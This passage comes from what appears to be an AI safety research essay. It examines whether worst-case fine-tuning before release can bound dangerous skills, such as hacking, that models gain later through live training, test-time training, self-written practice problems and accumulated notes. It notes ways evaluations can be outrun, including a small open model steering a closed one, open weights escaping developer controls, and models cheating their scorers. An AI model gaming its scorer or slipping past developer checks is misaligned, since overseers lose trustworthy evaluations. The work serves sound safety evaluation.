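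The reply is stronger when the data from real use consist of clicks than when they consist of corrections. Tencent's programmers were in effect writing demonstrations all day, and a security expert who fixes a model's failed attack teaches it much the same thing as an expert hired by an evaluator would. The evaluator's expert can concentrate on the dangerous task, but experts among the users may know things that the evaluator's expert does not.

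Developers could test the premise DATA directly, because they have usage records from earlier versions of their products. They would train one copy of a model on the evaluator's examples and another on those examples plus the records, continuing until both stop improving. If the second copy scored clearly higher on the dangerous task, the evaluator's data would lack something that users supply. Outside evaluators would probably have to rely on the developer to run this comparison, since the records contain customers' private work.

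## Whether evaluators can match the amount of training that real use provides

Even with well-chosen examples, an evaluator may train a model far less than its users will, which would make the premise EFFORT false. But the volume of text is a poor measure of training, so the premise could hold even though a popular product handles more text in a day than many laboratory training runs produce. Evaluators also don't have to match that volume if they can show that further training would add little.

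### What a training budget consists of

An evaluator's budget includes examples, tokens, computing power, staff time and calendar time. How much the model learns depends on both this budget and the quality of the training method.

A surplus of one resource often can't make up for a shortage of another. Doubling the number of chips from 80 to 160 cuts a job of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) from 52 days to about 26, but extra chips don't make cell cultures grow faster or people work faster. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), large studies of how much a model helps people cause harm can take months to plan, run and analyze.

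Even two runs with the same tokens and compute can have very different results. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model twice on equal budgets, and one run ended 14 points above the other. The difference came from how they divided each budget among environments, tasks and repeated attempts. An environment is the software setting an agent works in, including its tools, rules and the program that checks the result.

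To compare the three, He and colleagues increased one at a time and fitted this formula:

L = K × D^(−α) + L_min

L is the loss, which falls as the success rate rises. D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L_min is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The rest of the loss shrinks faster with D when α is larger. The third column below follows from α, and the costs are for one method of generating each kind of data artificially.

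| What the evaluator adds | α | Removable loss that disappears with 32 times as much | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 76% | $4.10 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 59% | $0.18 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 32% | $0.02 |

These values of α come from mathematics and programming, but the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject that the team tried. An evaluator who ran the same fifty hacking puzzles millions of times could match a product's token count and still teach the model much less.

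### A month of live training in numbers

Cursor's live training of its coding model Composer gives a rough idea of how much training evaluators have to match. At one cycle every five hours, the company can complete 144 cycles in 30 days. Jackson and colleagues say only that each cycle uses "billions of tokens". If each cycle uses 2 billion, 30 days of training would use 288 billion.

For comparison, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. That makes about 1.6 million attempts. If each attempt took 5,000 tokens, the run produced about 8 billion tokens, which Cursor would collect in less than a day.

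An evaluator could match the monthly total with about 58 million attempts of that length. At two cents each, the price in the table, they would cost about $1.2 million. That price is for a model with 8 billion weights, and the same number of attempts with a leading model would cost far more. Still, the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who had millions of dollars to spend, could afford the $1.2 million.

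But most of the 288 billion tokens would teach the model little about hacking. If an average session takes 100,000 tokens and one session in 1,000 involves security work, the month contains 2,880 relevant sessions. If each ends in one reaction from the user, and 80% of those reactions are right, together they provide about as much information as 800 reliable grades. Cheng and colleagues graded ten times as many attempts, about 8,000, in every training step.

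This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out users' corrections and the general habits that ordinary sessions can teach. But users bring many of the same problems repeatedly, and the table shows that repeated attempts are the least useful kind of data.

### Estimating where the gains run out

If a model's score levels off as training continues, an evaluator may be able to estimate the final level without training for as long as users will. The evaluator measures the score after several different amounts of training, fits a curve to the results and reads off the level at which the curve flattens.

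The largest published test of this idea is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems, and measured the success rate on those every 100 steps. Their curve is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

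Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point, 45%, after 10,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1.7, it scores 52.9% after 20,000 hours, 57.4% after 40,000 and 59.4% after 100,000. An evaluator who stopped at 40,000 hours could report the fitted ceiling of 60% as S(test) instead of the 57.4% the model reached. More training of the same kind should then not raise the model's score above the reported one.

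The method worked well in the longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the earliest stage, and estimated a ceiling of 64.5%. The model leveled off near 65%. Three shorter runs suggested an error of about 2 points in the estimated ceiling. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted progress up to 45,000.

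The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law, a common formula for the initial training of language models, to the same first half, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while the original curve still gave 64.5%.

### What can move the ceiling

A fitted ceiling applies only to the starting model, training data and method it was fitted to. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of one method from 52% to 61% just by doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early on ended up worse.

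A later experiment is somewhat reassuring. After combining the best choices into one method, the team undid them one at a time, and most of these variants had similar ceilings. If several good methods level off at about the same score, the evaluator has better evidence that the limit comes from the model rather than the training method.

A model that has stopped improving under one training method may improve again under another. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. With 512 attempts per problem, it started to improve again, while further training with 16 made it worse. An evaluator who had fitted a curve to the first 3,000 steps would have estimated only how far training with 16 attempts could improve the model. A developer can at least give evaluators the method it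 plans to use on the released product.

The ceiling also depends on what the model learned before. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model had become at predicting human moves, the higher it scored after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A similar pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematical text. If a product's model keeps learning from its users' code and documents, its starting point could change in the same way, and the curve measured earlier would no longer apply.

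*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for a limit of this kind across many models by examining what score developers can realistically expect from a given amount of initial training. According to the paper, models trained with similar compute differ substantially on particular skills, so an average across models would be a poor upper limit for any one of them.

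### When the curve misleads

The method assumes that the evaluator can see the curve begin to flatten. Shen and colleagues argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably unless the training runs are long enough to reach it, and most of their runs were too short. They therefore used a simpler formula with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly and were often nearly impossible to tell apart. The team then continued training to step 350, using almost twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one also trained on programming problems leveled off. An evaluator could not have known from the first 200 steps which pattern to expect.

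Predictions were also more reliable on familiar tasks. The curves were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training data, so the curves' small error doesn't show that evaluators could predict hacking skill from training on puzzles.

A sudden jump is more dangerous than a slow rise because performance can stay flat until it happens. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a small model puzzles in an invented programming language. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each test puzzle. The researchers first rewarded it for passing some of a program's tests, then only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. An evaluator who stopped 400 steps after the switch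 would have reported a maximum success rate near zero.

The partial rewards were essential, because training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. Partial scores can also help evaluators see progress before a model's first complete success, if they record how far it gets into a network and not only whether it takes over the last machine.

Games allow predictions across larger increases in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used small training runs in two games to predict performance with up to 100 times more compute. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so the team used a version of Elo, the chess rating system, based on which of two trained agents did better in the same game. But in one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. Partly for this reason, the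 team argues against expecting such laws in every environment. The ratings kept rising with each tenfold increase in compute, so the results support a forecast for a stated budget but not a permanent ceiling.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast of stronger models

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to predict what a later, stronger model will do without fine-tuning. This matters for models that keep learning after release, because broad experience could make such a model resemble its successor.

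The early work is by Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They studied emergence, the point at which models that had only been guessing at a task start to do better than chance. Fine-tuning on the task moved this point toward weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They described the shift as:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

E is the emergence point, which they measured by how well a model predicts text, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. They got the other three numbers by fitting the formula to data from fine-tuned small models. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict how good a model would have to be to manage the task without fine-tuning.

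Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against larger models that already existed. The method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute as those used to make the prediction on a test of general knowledge, and up to 3.9 times as much on one of school mathematics. On two other language tests, the limits were only 1.9 and 2.3 times. They also predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion weights to start solving a set of hard programming problems, but no such model existed to test the prediction. They acknowledged that OpenAI had made predictions across a 1,000-fold difference in compute, though only for abilities that smaller models already showed.

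Later work has moved toward forecasting specific behaviors. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists Snell's method alongside attempts to predict whether a model will learn to cheat its reward. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes stricter predictions about when a language model will develop induction heads, internal circuits that help it continue repeated patterns. Each prediction has a date and an error range fixed in advance. The method raised no false alarms in 18 training runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability. This is good progress on predicting timing, but continuing patterns is a much simpler ability than breaking into a network.

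*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a way to assess new versions of a model with fewer human trials. Evaluators would use past experiments to learn how ordinary test scores relate to the harm people can do with a model's help, then estimate that harm from the new version's scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks or when an estimate is worrying. For a system that changes every few hours, these estimates could show which version needs another round of worst-case fine-tuning.

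### One evaluator against many users

How much training the evaluator has to match depends on whether the developer merges what the system learns from different users. If a million users each had a separate copy and shared the 288 billion tokens equally, each copy would get 288,000 tokens a month, which an evaluator can easily exceed. A determined attacker could give a private copy much more, all of it about hacking, but would still be one person or group competing with a well-funded laboratory.

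Cursor instead merges feedback from many users into one model. The main advantage is variety, since those users work on many codebases. He et al. tested the value of variety with compute fixed and the number of environments held at 64. When the environments came from eight software projects instead of one, the model's success rate on unfamiliar projects rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

Evaluators can buy some of this variety. New projects were the best use of money as long as each cost less than about $40 to prepare, but He et al. think a real project with working tests probably costs more. A company whose customers bring their own projects pays much less for each one.

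Merging also dilutes rare subjects, and training on one subject can make a model worse at another. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Ordinary programming work could therefore make one product better at hacking and another worse, and an evaluator can't tell from the number of users which effect to expect.

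The hardest case may be a copy shared by a group of users, rather than one copy per user or one for everyone. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. A version for security companies would get a steady supply of relevant tasks, many of them from experts, and the variety that comes from many workplaces.

### Setting a budget

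Evaluators can set a budget by doubling it until they can afford to be wrong about the shape of the curve. The steps are:

1. Gather at least as many different dangerous tasks and environments as the product is likely to meet, and give partial credit where possible.
2. Train with the developer's own update method and at least one other strong method, and keep the higher score.
3. Double the compute until each doubling adds no more than the one before. Early in training the gains per doubling can still be growing, which makes any forecast too low.
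4. Fit the curve to the first half of the longest run and check that it predicts the second half.
5. Assume that the score will keep rising at the latest rate, even if the fitted curve flattens.

The largest amount of training for which the score should stay below the danger line is then:

C_max = C_test × 2^((D − S − e) / g)

C_test is the evaluator's largest budget, and g is the gain from the last doubling. As in the formula for re-testing intervals, D is the danger threshold, S is the tested score, and e is the error allowance.

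Suppose a model scores 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 20,000 and 56% after 40,000. Danger begins at 70%, and the evaluator allows 4 points for error, so the score can rise another 10 points, to 66%. At 3 points per doubling, that takes three and a third doublings, which puts C_max at about 400,000 GPU-hours, ten times the largest run. The evaluator would report the forecast score of 66% as S(test) and keep the 4 points as a margin.

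To turn this into a date, the evaluator needs to know how much training a month of real use provides. The developer could update a copy of the model on a month of records from an earlier product and measure its gain in hacking skill. The evaluator would then look up how many GPU-hours of worst-case training produce the same gain. If it takes 40,000 GPU-hours, a month of real use provides as much training as the evaluator's whole run, but the bound should still last about ten months. If the dangerous score were 63% instead of 70%, C_max would be only 80,000 GPU-hours, and the bound would last two months.

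This calculation doesn't help when the model never succeeds and evaluators can't give partial credit. The curve is then flat, and Sun's experiment showed that a flat curve can end in a jump. More compute also can't replace a year of laboratory experiments for which no past results exist.

Sometimes an evaluator could match the amount of training but not its variety, for example when a version of the model learns from hundreds of security companies' private systems. The developer could then limit what it merges into the model or test each update before release. It can do neither if the weights are open, so a score that rises with every doubling of training will eventually cross the threshold for danger.

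## Training on the task at hand and on self-made practice problems

Evaluators can only fine-tune a model for dangers they foresee, which makes TARGET the hardest of the four premises to guarantee. If a deployed system can update its weights on whatever problem a user brings, or on practice problems it writes itself, it can train for a task that no evaluator thought of. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and both depend on a reliable way to score the model's attempts.

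### How TTT-Discover works

Test-time training means updating a model's weights on the very problem it is trying to solve. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced a version called TTT-Discover, which looks for a record-breaking solution to a single problem. One of their problems was to write a program that does a particular matrix calculation on a graphics chip as fast as possible. The system works on it in a loop:

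1. Software picks eight solutions from a store, which at first holds only a slow starting program. It favors solutions that have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each one, or 512 in total.
3. Software checks that each new program gives correct results and times it. Faster programs score higher, and incorrect ones score zero.
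4. The new programs and their scores go into the store.
5. The training algorithm updates the weights once, using all 512 attempts.
6. The loop starts again. After 50 rounds, the fastest program found is the result.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the model's average score. Someone who wants a record cares only about the best attempt, so TTT-Discover maximizes a different quantity:

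J = log E[e^(βR)]

R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much extra weight the best attempts get. Suppose a safe approach always scores 5, while a risky one scores 10 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest. The safe approach has the higher average, 5 compared with 1. But with β = 1, J is 5 for the safe approach and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training moves the model toward the risky one. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small β gives little weight to the tiny improvements near the end, so the software adjusts β for each starting solution.

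Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a small add-on to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of all the model's weights. Each problem took 25,600 attempts and cost about $500.

### Results against people and against repeated attempts

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the unchanged model. Nobody knows the exact answer to any of the three mathematics problems, but a better construction proves a tighter limit on it.

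| Problem | Better result is | Best human | Unchanged model, best of 25,600 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an Nvidia H100 chip (millionths of a second) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
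| Programming contest, geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling | Higher | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Most of these results were new records. The exception in the table is the second inequality, where an earlier AI system, AlphaEvolve, had already reached 0.961. TTT-Discover also failed to beat the best human program for a different calculation on an AMD chip. In the geometry contest, its lead is only about 0.01%, and it started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

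Much of the improvement came from building on earlier solutions. In a separate comparison on the matrix program, the model's best time fell from 5,352 when each attempt started from scratch to 2,061 when it could reuse earlier solutions, with no change to its weights. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning to reuse lowered the time only to 1,986, but adding training that favored the best attempts lowered it to 1,203, which beat the human record. Training without reuse barely helped, with a best time of 5,274.

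Weight updates don't always help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, ran the same search with the weights fixed. On the first inequality, the small model Qwen3-8B did as well without training as with it. For gpt-oss-120b, training improved the result from 1.50597 to 1.50287.

Using a released model's repeated attempts to estimate the most it could gain from reinforcement learning can set too low a ceiling. The best matrix program from 25,600 attempts took 4.6 times as long to run as the one from TTT-Discover. Independent attempts can't build on each other, so evaluators should at least let the model reuse its earlier solutions, although even that would have set the ceiling too low in this case.

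OpenAI's worst-case test of this same model covered hacking and biological threats. The new records don't refute that test, since cleaning up gene data is a very different skill. They are more relevant to AI self-improvement, which OpenAI left out. Writing faster chip programs is part of AI research, and $500 of training was enough to beat the best human entry in a contest. One fast program is still far from automated research, so OpenAI may well be right that the model was far from its danger threshold. But evaluators who plan to skip an area because a model seems weak in it should first try training the model on single tasks from that area.

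### A separate copy for every task

Even when evaluators have named the right kind of task, they can underestimate a system that trains on each one separately. They usually fine-tune one model on many tasks and report its average score. With test-time training, users can have a different copy for every task. If s(θ, x) is the score that weights θ reach on task x, then:

max over θ of [average over x of s(θ, x)] ≤ average over x of [max over θ of s(θ, x)]

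The left side is the best average that a single model can reach, and the right side is the average when each task gets its own weights. Suppose a model trained on attacks against both web servers and phones scores 70% on each. Two copies, one trained only on web servers and the other only on phones, might each score 90% on the target they trained on. The evaluator would report 70%, but an attacker with both copies would get 90%.

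Evaluators normally keep the final test tasks out of the training data so that the model can't memorize the answers. This precaution makes the score too low for a system that will train on the task it is given. Evaluators should let such a system train on the final tasks too, with the scorer but not the solutions, as a user would have.

### Practice problems that a model writes for itself

TTT-Discover needs someone to supply the problem. In a self-generated curriculum, the model writes its own practice problems and trains on them. The main difficulty is knowing which answers are right.

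In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the programming language Python to check a model's answers to problems it had written itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then tries to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. If it solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, it earns a reward of 1 − p for writing that problem, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem it always solves also earns nothing, while one it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The model therefore learns to write problems that are hard but possible.

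Starting from one trivial program, a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practiced only on code, so a developer watching for mathematics practice would have seen none. Some of that gain may be ability the model already had, since other Qwen models have improved greatly after training on a single problem.

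Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. On the kinds of problems they practiced, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained models without an outside checker. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, a second copy answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the most common one. Over three rounds, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests, but it lost about 2.5 of them in the fourth, probably because the questions got harder and the most common answer was wrong more often. GPT-4o judged that the share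 of correct answers in the training data fell from 79% to 63%.

One experiment by Huang and colleagues comes close to directly testing a fine-tuned ceiling. The original 4-billion-weight model scored 49.0% after fine-tuning on problems with known answers. When it first practiced on its own questions for two rounds, it scored 51.3% after the same fine-tuning. For an 8-billion-weight model, three rounds of practice raised the score from 53.2% to 56.8%. An evaluator who had only the problems with known answers would have set a ceiling that the model could later exceed by 2 to 4 points. A modest safety margin would cover that difference, and the evaluator could also have included the practice rounds in the test.

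In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write study notes. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it, is fine-tuned on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. A Qwen model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any of this training, and only 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

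Most of that gain came in the first two rounds, and the model gradually forgot old passages as it learned new ones. The method also needs a set of questions with answers for every passage. In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on abstract puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% once it had learned to choose well. But the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, chosen from ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

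The study notes matter for evaluators who fine-tune a model on dangerous documents, because training on the documents as written may teach the model much less than it could learn from them. Having a model rewrite the documents first would improve worst-case fine-tuning inexpensively.

### Easier versions of a hard problem

A model that fails every attempt at a problem can still benefit from practice problems if some of them are easier versions of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses such practice problems for mathematical proofs, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. For each hard theorem, a Gemini model writes variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof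 trains on the variants and the theorem together, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to determine which attempts succeed.

AlphaProof proved 43.7% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems when it could search for 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Training on variants of each problem raised this to 53.9% with 50 chip-days per problem, and to 58.3% with 500. The longest training used a thousand times as much computing as the search, so a longer search might have achieved part of the gain. The benefit also varied by subject, and after this training AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

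A model that writes its own problems can also learn to write useless ones. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that such training stops working in long runs because the problem-writer earns reward by writing artificially complicated theorems that don't help the solver. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same tendency and propose rewarding variety. Bailey and colleagues instead gave the model a third role, as a guide that rates each new problem for naturalness and relevance to the theorems still unsolved. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-weight model solved more problems than a 671-billion-weight model given four attempts at each.

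Bailey and colleagues also estimated the level at which their best conventional reinforcement learning would stop improving. The guided version passed that level in fewer than 80 rounds. A better way of choosing problems can therefore raise a plateau, so the plateaus of the 2025 methods are poor evidence of what a model can learn.

Others have built on TTT-Discover. In *MELD* (2026), several agents train on one problem at the same time, each with its own weights. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes training a model to improve the software around the problem-solver. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests ideas, while a stronger model that writes the solutions stays frozen. This last approach could weaken the protection that developers get from keeping their weights private. In principle, a user could train a small open model to direct a closed one through ordinary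 prompts, although the developer might notice the thousands of requests this would take.

### Which dangerous tasks have a usable score

These methods work best with a score that a computer can calculate and that the model can't easily cheat. For TTT-Discover, the score also has to rise in small steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say it can't yet handle problems where an attempt either succeeds or fails, or where nobody can verify the result. OpenAI's hacking challenges are pass-or-fail, because a player either finds the hidden text or doesn't. An attacker would have to add partial credit or write easier versions of the challenges, as AlphaProof does with its problems.

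Cheating is especially damaging when training favors the highest score. If one attempt gets a high score by cheating, it goes into the store as a great success and later attempts build on it. Even a score earned without cheating can leave out something important. The organizers of the chip-programming contest praised TTT-Discover's matrix program but warned that its lower-precision arithmetic could cause errors in full workloads. Eric Sun, who reviewed the gene-data result, cautioned that a better score might not lead to new biological insight.

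The main dangers differ a lot in how well a computer can score them:

| Dangerous task | What a computer could score | Why the score might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Whether an input makes the program fail, and how far it gets | Many failures are useless to an attacker |
| Taking over a company's network | Steps completed on a simulated copy | The real network may differ from the copy |
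| Speeding up AI research | How fast a program runs or how well a trained model performs | Each score covers only a small part of research |
| Creating a biological threat | Predictions by other software | A design can fool the software and fail in a laboratory |
| Defrauding people | Reactions of a simulated victim | Tricks that work on a simulation may not work on people |

Software is the most exposed area, because an attacker can copy a program and test it millions of times without anyone noticing. A laboratory experiment can take weeks, so 25,600 attempts would not be feasible. Researchers are also extending self-made practice to tasks that are harder to score. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), for example, a model writes questions for an agent that has to search for the answers, without using any questions or answers from people.

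### Running the same loop before release

Supporters of the ceiling can reply that evaluators could use these methods first. This is a good answer for a task that the evaluators have named and can score. At $500 per run, $1 million buys about 2,000 runs of TTT-Discover, or 51 million attempts. If each of OpenAI's 264 training challenges in hacking had a suitable score, a separate run on every one would cost $132,000, and $1 million would pay for the whole set seven times.

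The $500 covers the model but not the scoring, so the full cost would be higher. In the mathematics problems, the program from each attempt could run for up to ten minutes, so scoring one run could take up to 4,300 hours of computing. A leading model would also cost more than gpt-oss-120b. If it cost twenty times as much per run, $1 million would pay for only 100 runs.

The scorers may be the largest expense. If a specialist needs a week to build a scorer that the model can't cheat, building 2,000 would take about 40 years of work. Evaluators can reduce this work by reusing one scorer for many similar tasks, such as finding flaws in different programs.

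However large the budget, fine-tuning before release can't bound what a model learns on a task that no evaluator thought to test. Suppose a user has a detailed simulator of a city's traffic lights and asks the system to find the signals that would cause the worst possible jam. The simulator provides the kind of gradual score that TTT-Discover needs. An evaluator who had only tested attacks on office networks would have little idea how severe a jam a $500 run could find.

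Evaluators cannot reliably allow for such cases by measuring how much a run usually adds on a broad sample of harmless tasks, because the gains vary too much. Compared with the best of the unchanged model's attempts, TTT-Discover improved the result on Erdős's problem only in the fifth decimal place but made the matrix program 4.6 times as fast.

Controlling the training may work better than predicting its results. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can require users to submit their scorer, check what it measures, and then refuse the run or test the resulting copy. It can also restrict what a model practices on, as Zhao and colleagues did when they rejected any model-written program that used certain sensitive software packages. None of these controls apply to open weights, so anyone with $500 and a suitable scorer can train gpt-oss-120b on a task that OpenAI never tested.

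## Memory and accumulated notes as a way to learn without changing weights

Developers who control a model's training can refuse a dangerous training run, but an agent that takes notes can learn without one. Its weights stay as evaluators tested them, while its accumulated notes change what it does. If no practical training run could produce an ability the agent gains this way, the premise CHANNEL would be false, and even thorough worst-case fine-tuning could underestimate what today's leading products can learn to do.

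### What agents write down

The simplest thing an agent can store is a record of a past attempt, which software retrieves when a similar task comes up. An agent can also store a workflow, which is a routine extracted from successful attempts, such as the steps for finding an order on a shopping site. It can store more general lessons too, including ones from failures, such as "check for a second page before counting the results". Some agents also save programs they have written, or rewrite their own standing instructions.

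Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, compared three kinds of notes on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The weights stayed fixed throughout, and the table gives the share of tasks each agent completed:

| What the agent stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Past attempts | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
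| Workflows | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Lessons | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Storing past attempts in memory added a point or two, and storing workflows made Claude slightly worse. Storing lessons drawn from past attempts added between 4.6 and 8.3 points. An evaluator who gave a test agent only its old attempts could therefore miss most of what it would gain from such lessons. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may gain more or less.

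### Two methods, step by step

The agent in the last row of the table works in a loop:

1. Software compares the new task with the store and puts the most relevant lessons in the agent's prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without an answer key.
4. The model extracts strategies from a success or mistakes to avoid from a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence summary and the advice itself.
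5. Software adds the lessons to the store, and the next task begins.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. It was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. Answer keys therefore give an evaluator less of an advantage over ordinary use when a model learns from notes than when it learns by reinforcement learning.

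On those same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 49.7% in a single attempt with lessons, compared with 42.2% for the best of five attempts without memory. Evaluators who used five attempts by the released model to estimate the upper limit of its later gains would have set that limit too low.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, developed a method known as ACE, in which an agent maintains one long "playbook" of advice. The same model plays three roles, so none of the gain comes from a stronger model's help:

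1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector studies the attempt and its outcome and works out what to learn from them.
3. The curator turns these lessons into short entries. Ordinary software then merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

Small edits protect the playbook from a failure that affected an earlier method, in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no notes.

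On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without answer keys, it still reached 57.2% because the agent could see whether its code had worked. The agent got less feedback on financial tests, and its score for labeling terms in company reports fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn during the test without correct answers. Hacking is more like AppWorld, since a computer usually shows whether a command worked.

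### Eight methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared memory with weight-based learning more broadly. Most of its experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and eight methods from four families. The prompt-based methods were ACE and GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The supervised methods were ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT, which also pulls the model toward its previous version. The reinforcement-learning methods were GRPO and SDPO. The compression methods included Cartridges, which condenses documents into a small trained block that the model reads like a prompt.

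In the first test, the model learned tool use, then financial calculation, then biology, with 500 examples of each. The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month and a control set that had not. In the third, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise.

| Method | Three subjects in a row | Changed facts | Share prices in later years |
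|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Learned finance fastest, then lost almost all of the gain | Largest gain, with some loss on unchanged facts | Got worse |
| SDFT | Finished all three at or above its starting level | Little gain, with a large loss on unchanged facts | Rose to about 62% |
| GRPO | Less clear-cut | Gained 1.6 points on average | Got worse |
| Cartridges | Little steady improvement | Close to the starting level | Steady at 55–58% |

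GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage and returned nearly to its starting level after biology. ACE showed the same pattern but was a little more stable. SDFT was the best at keeping what it had learned.

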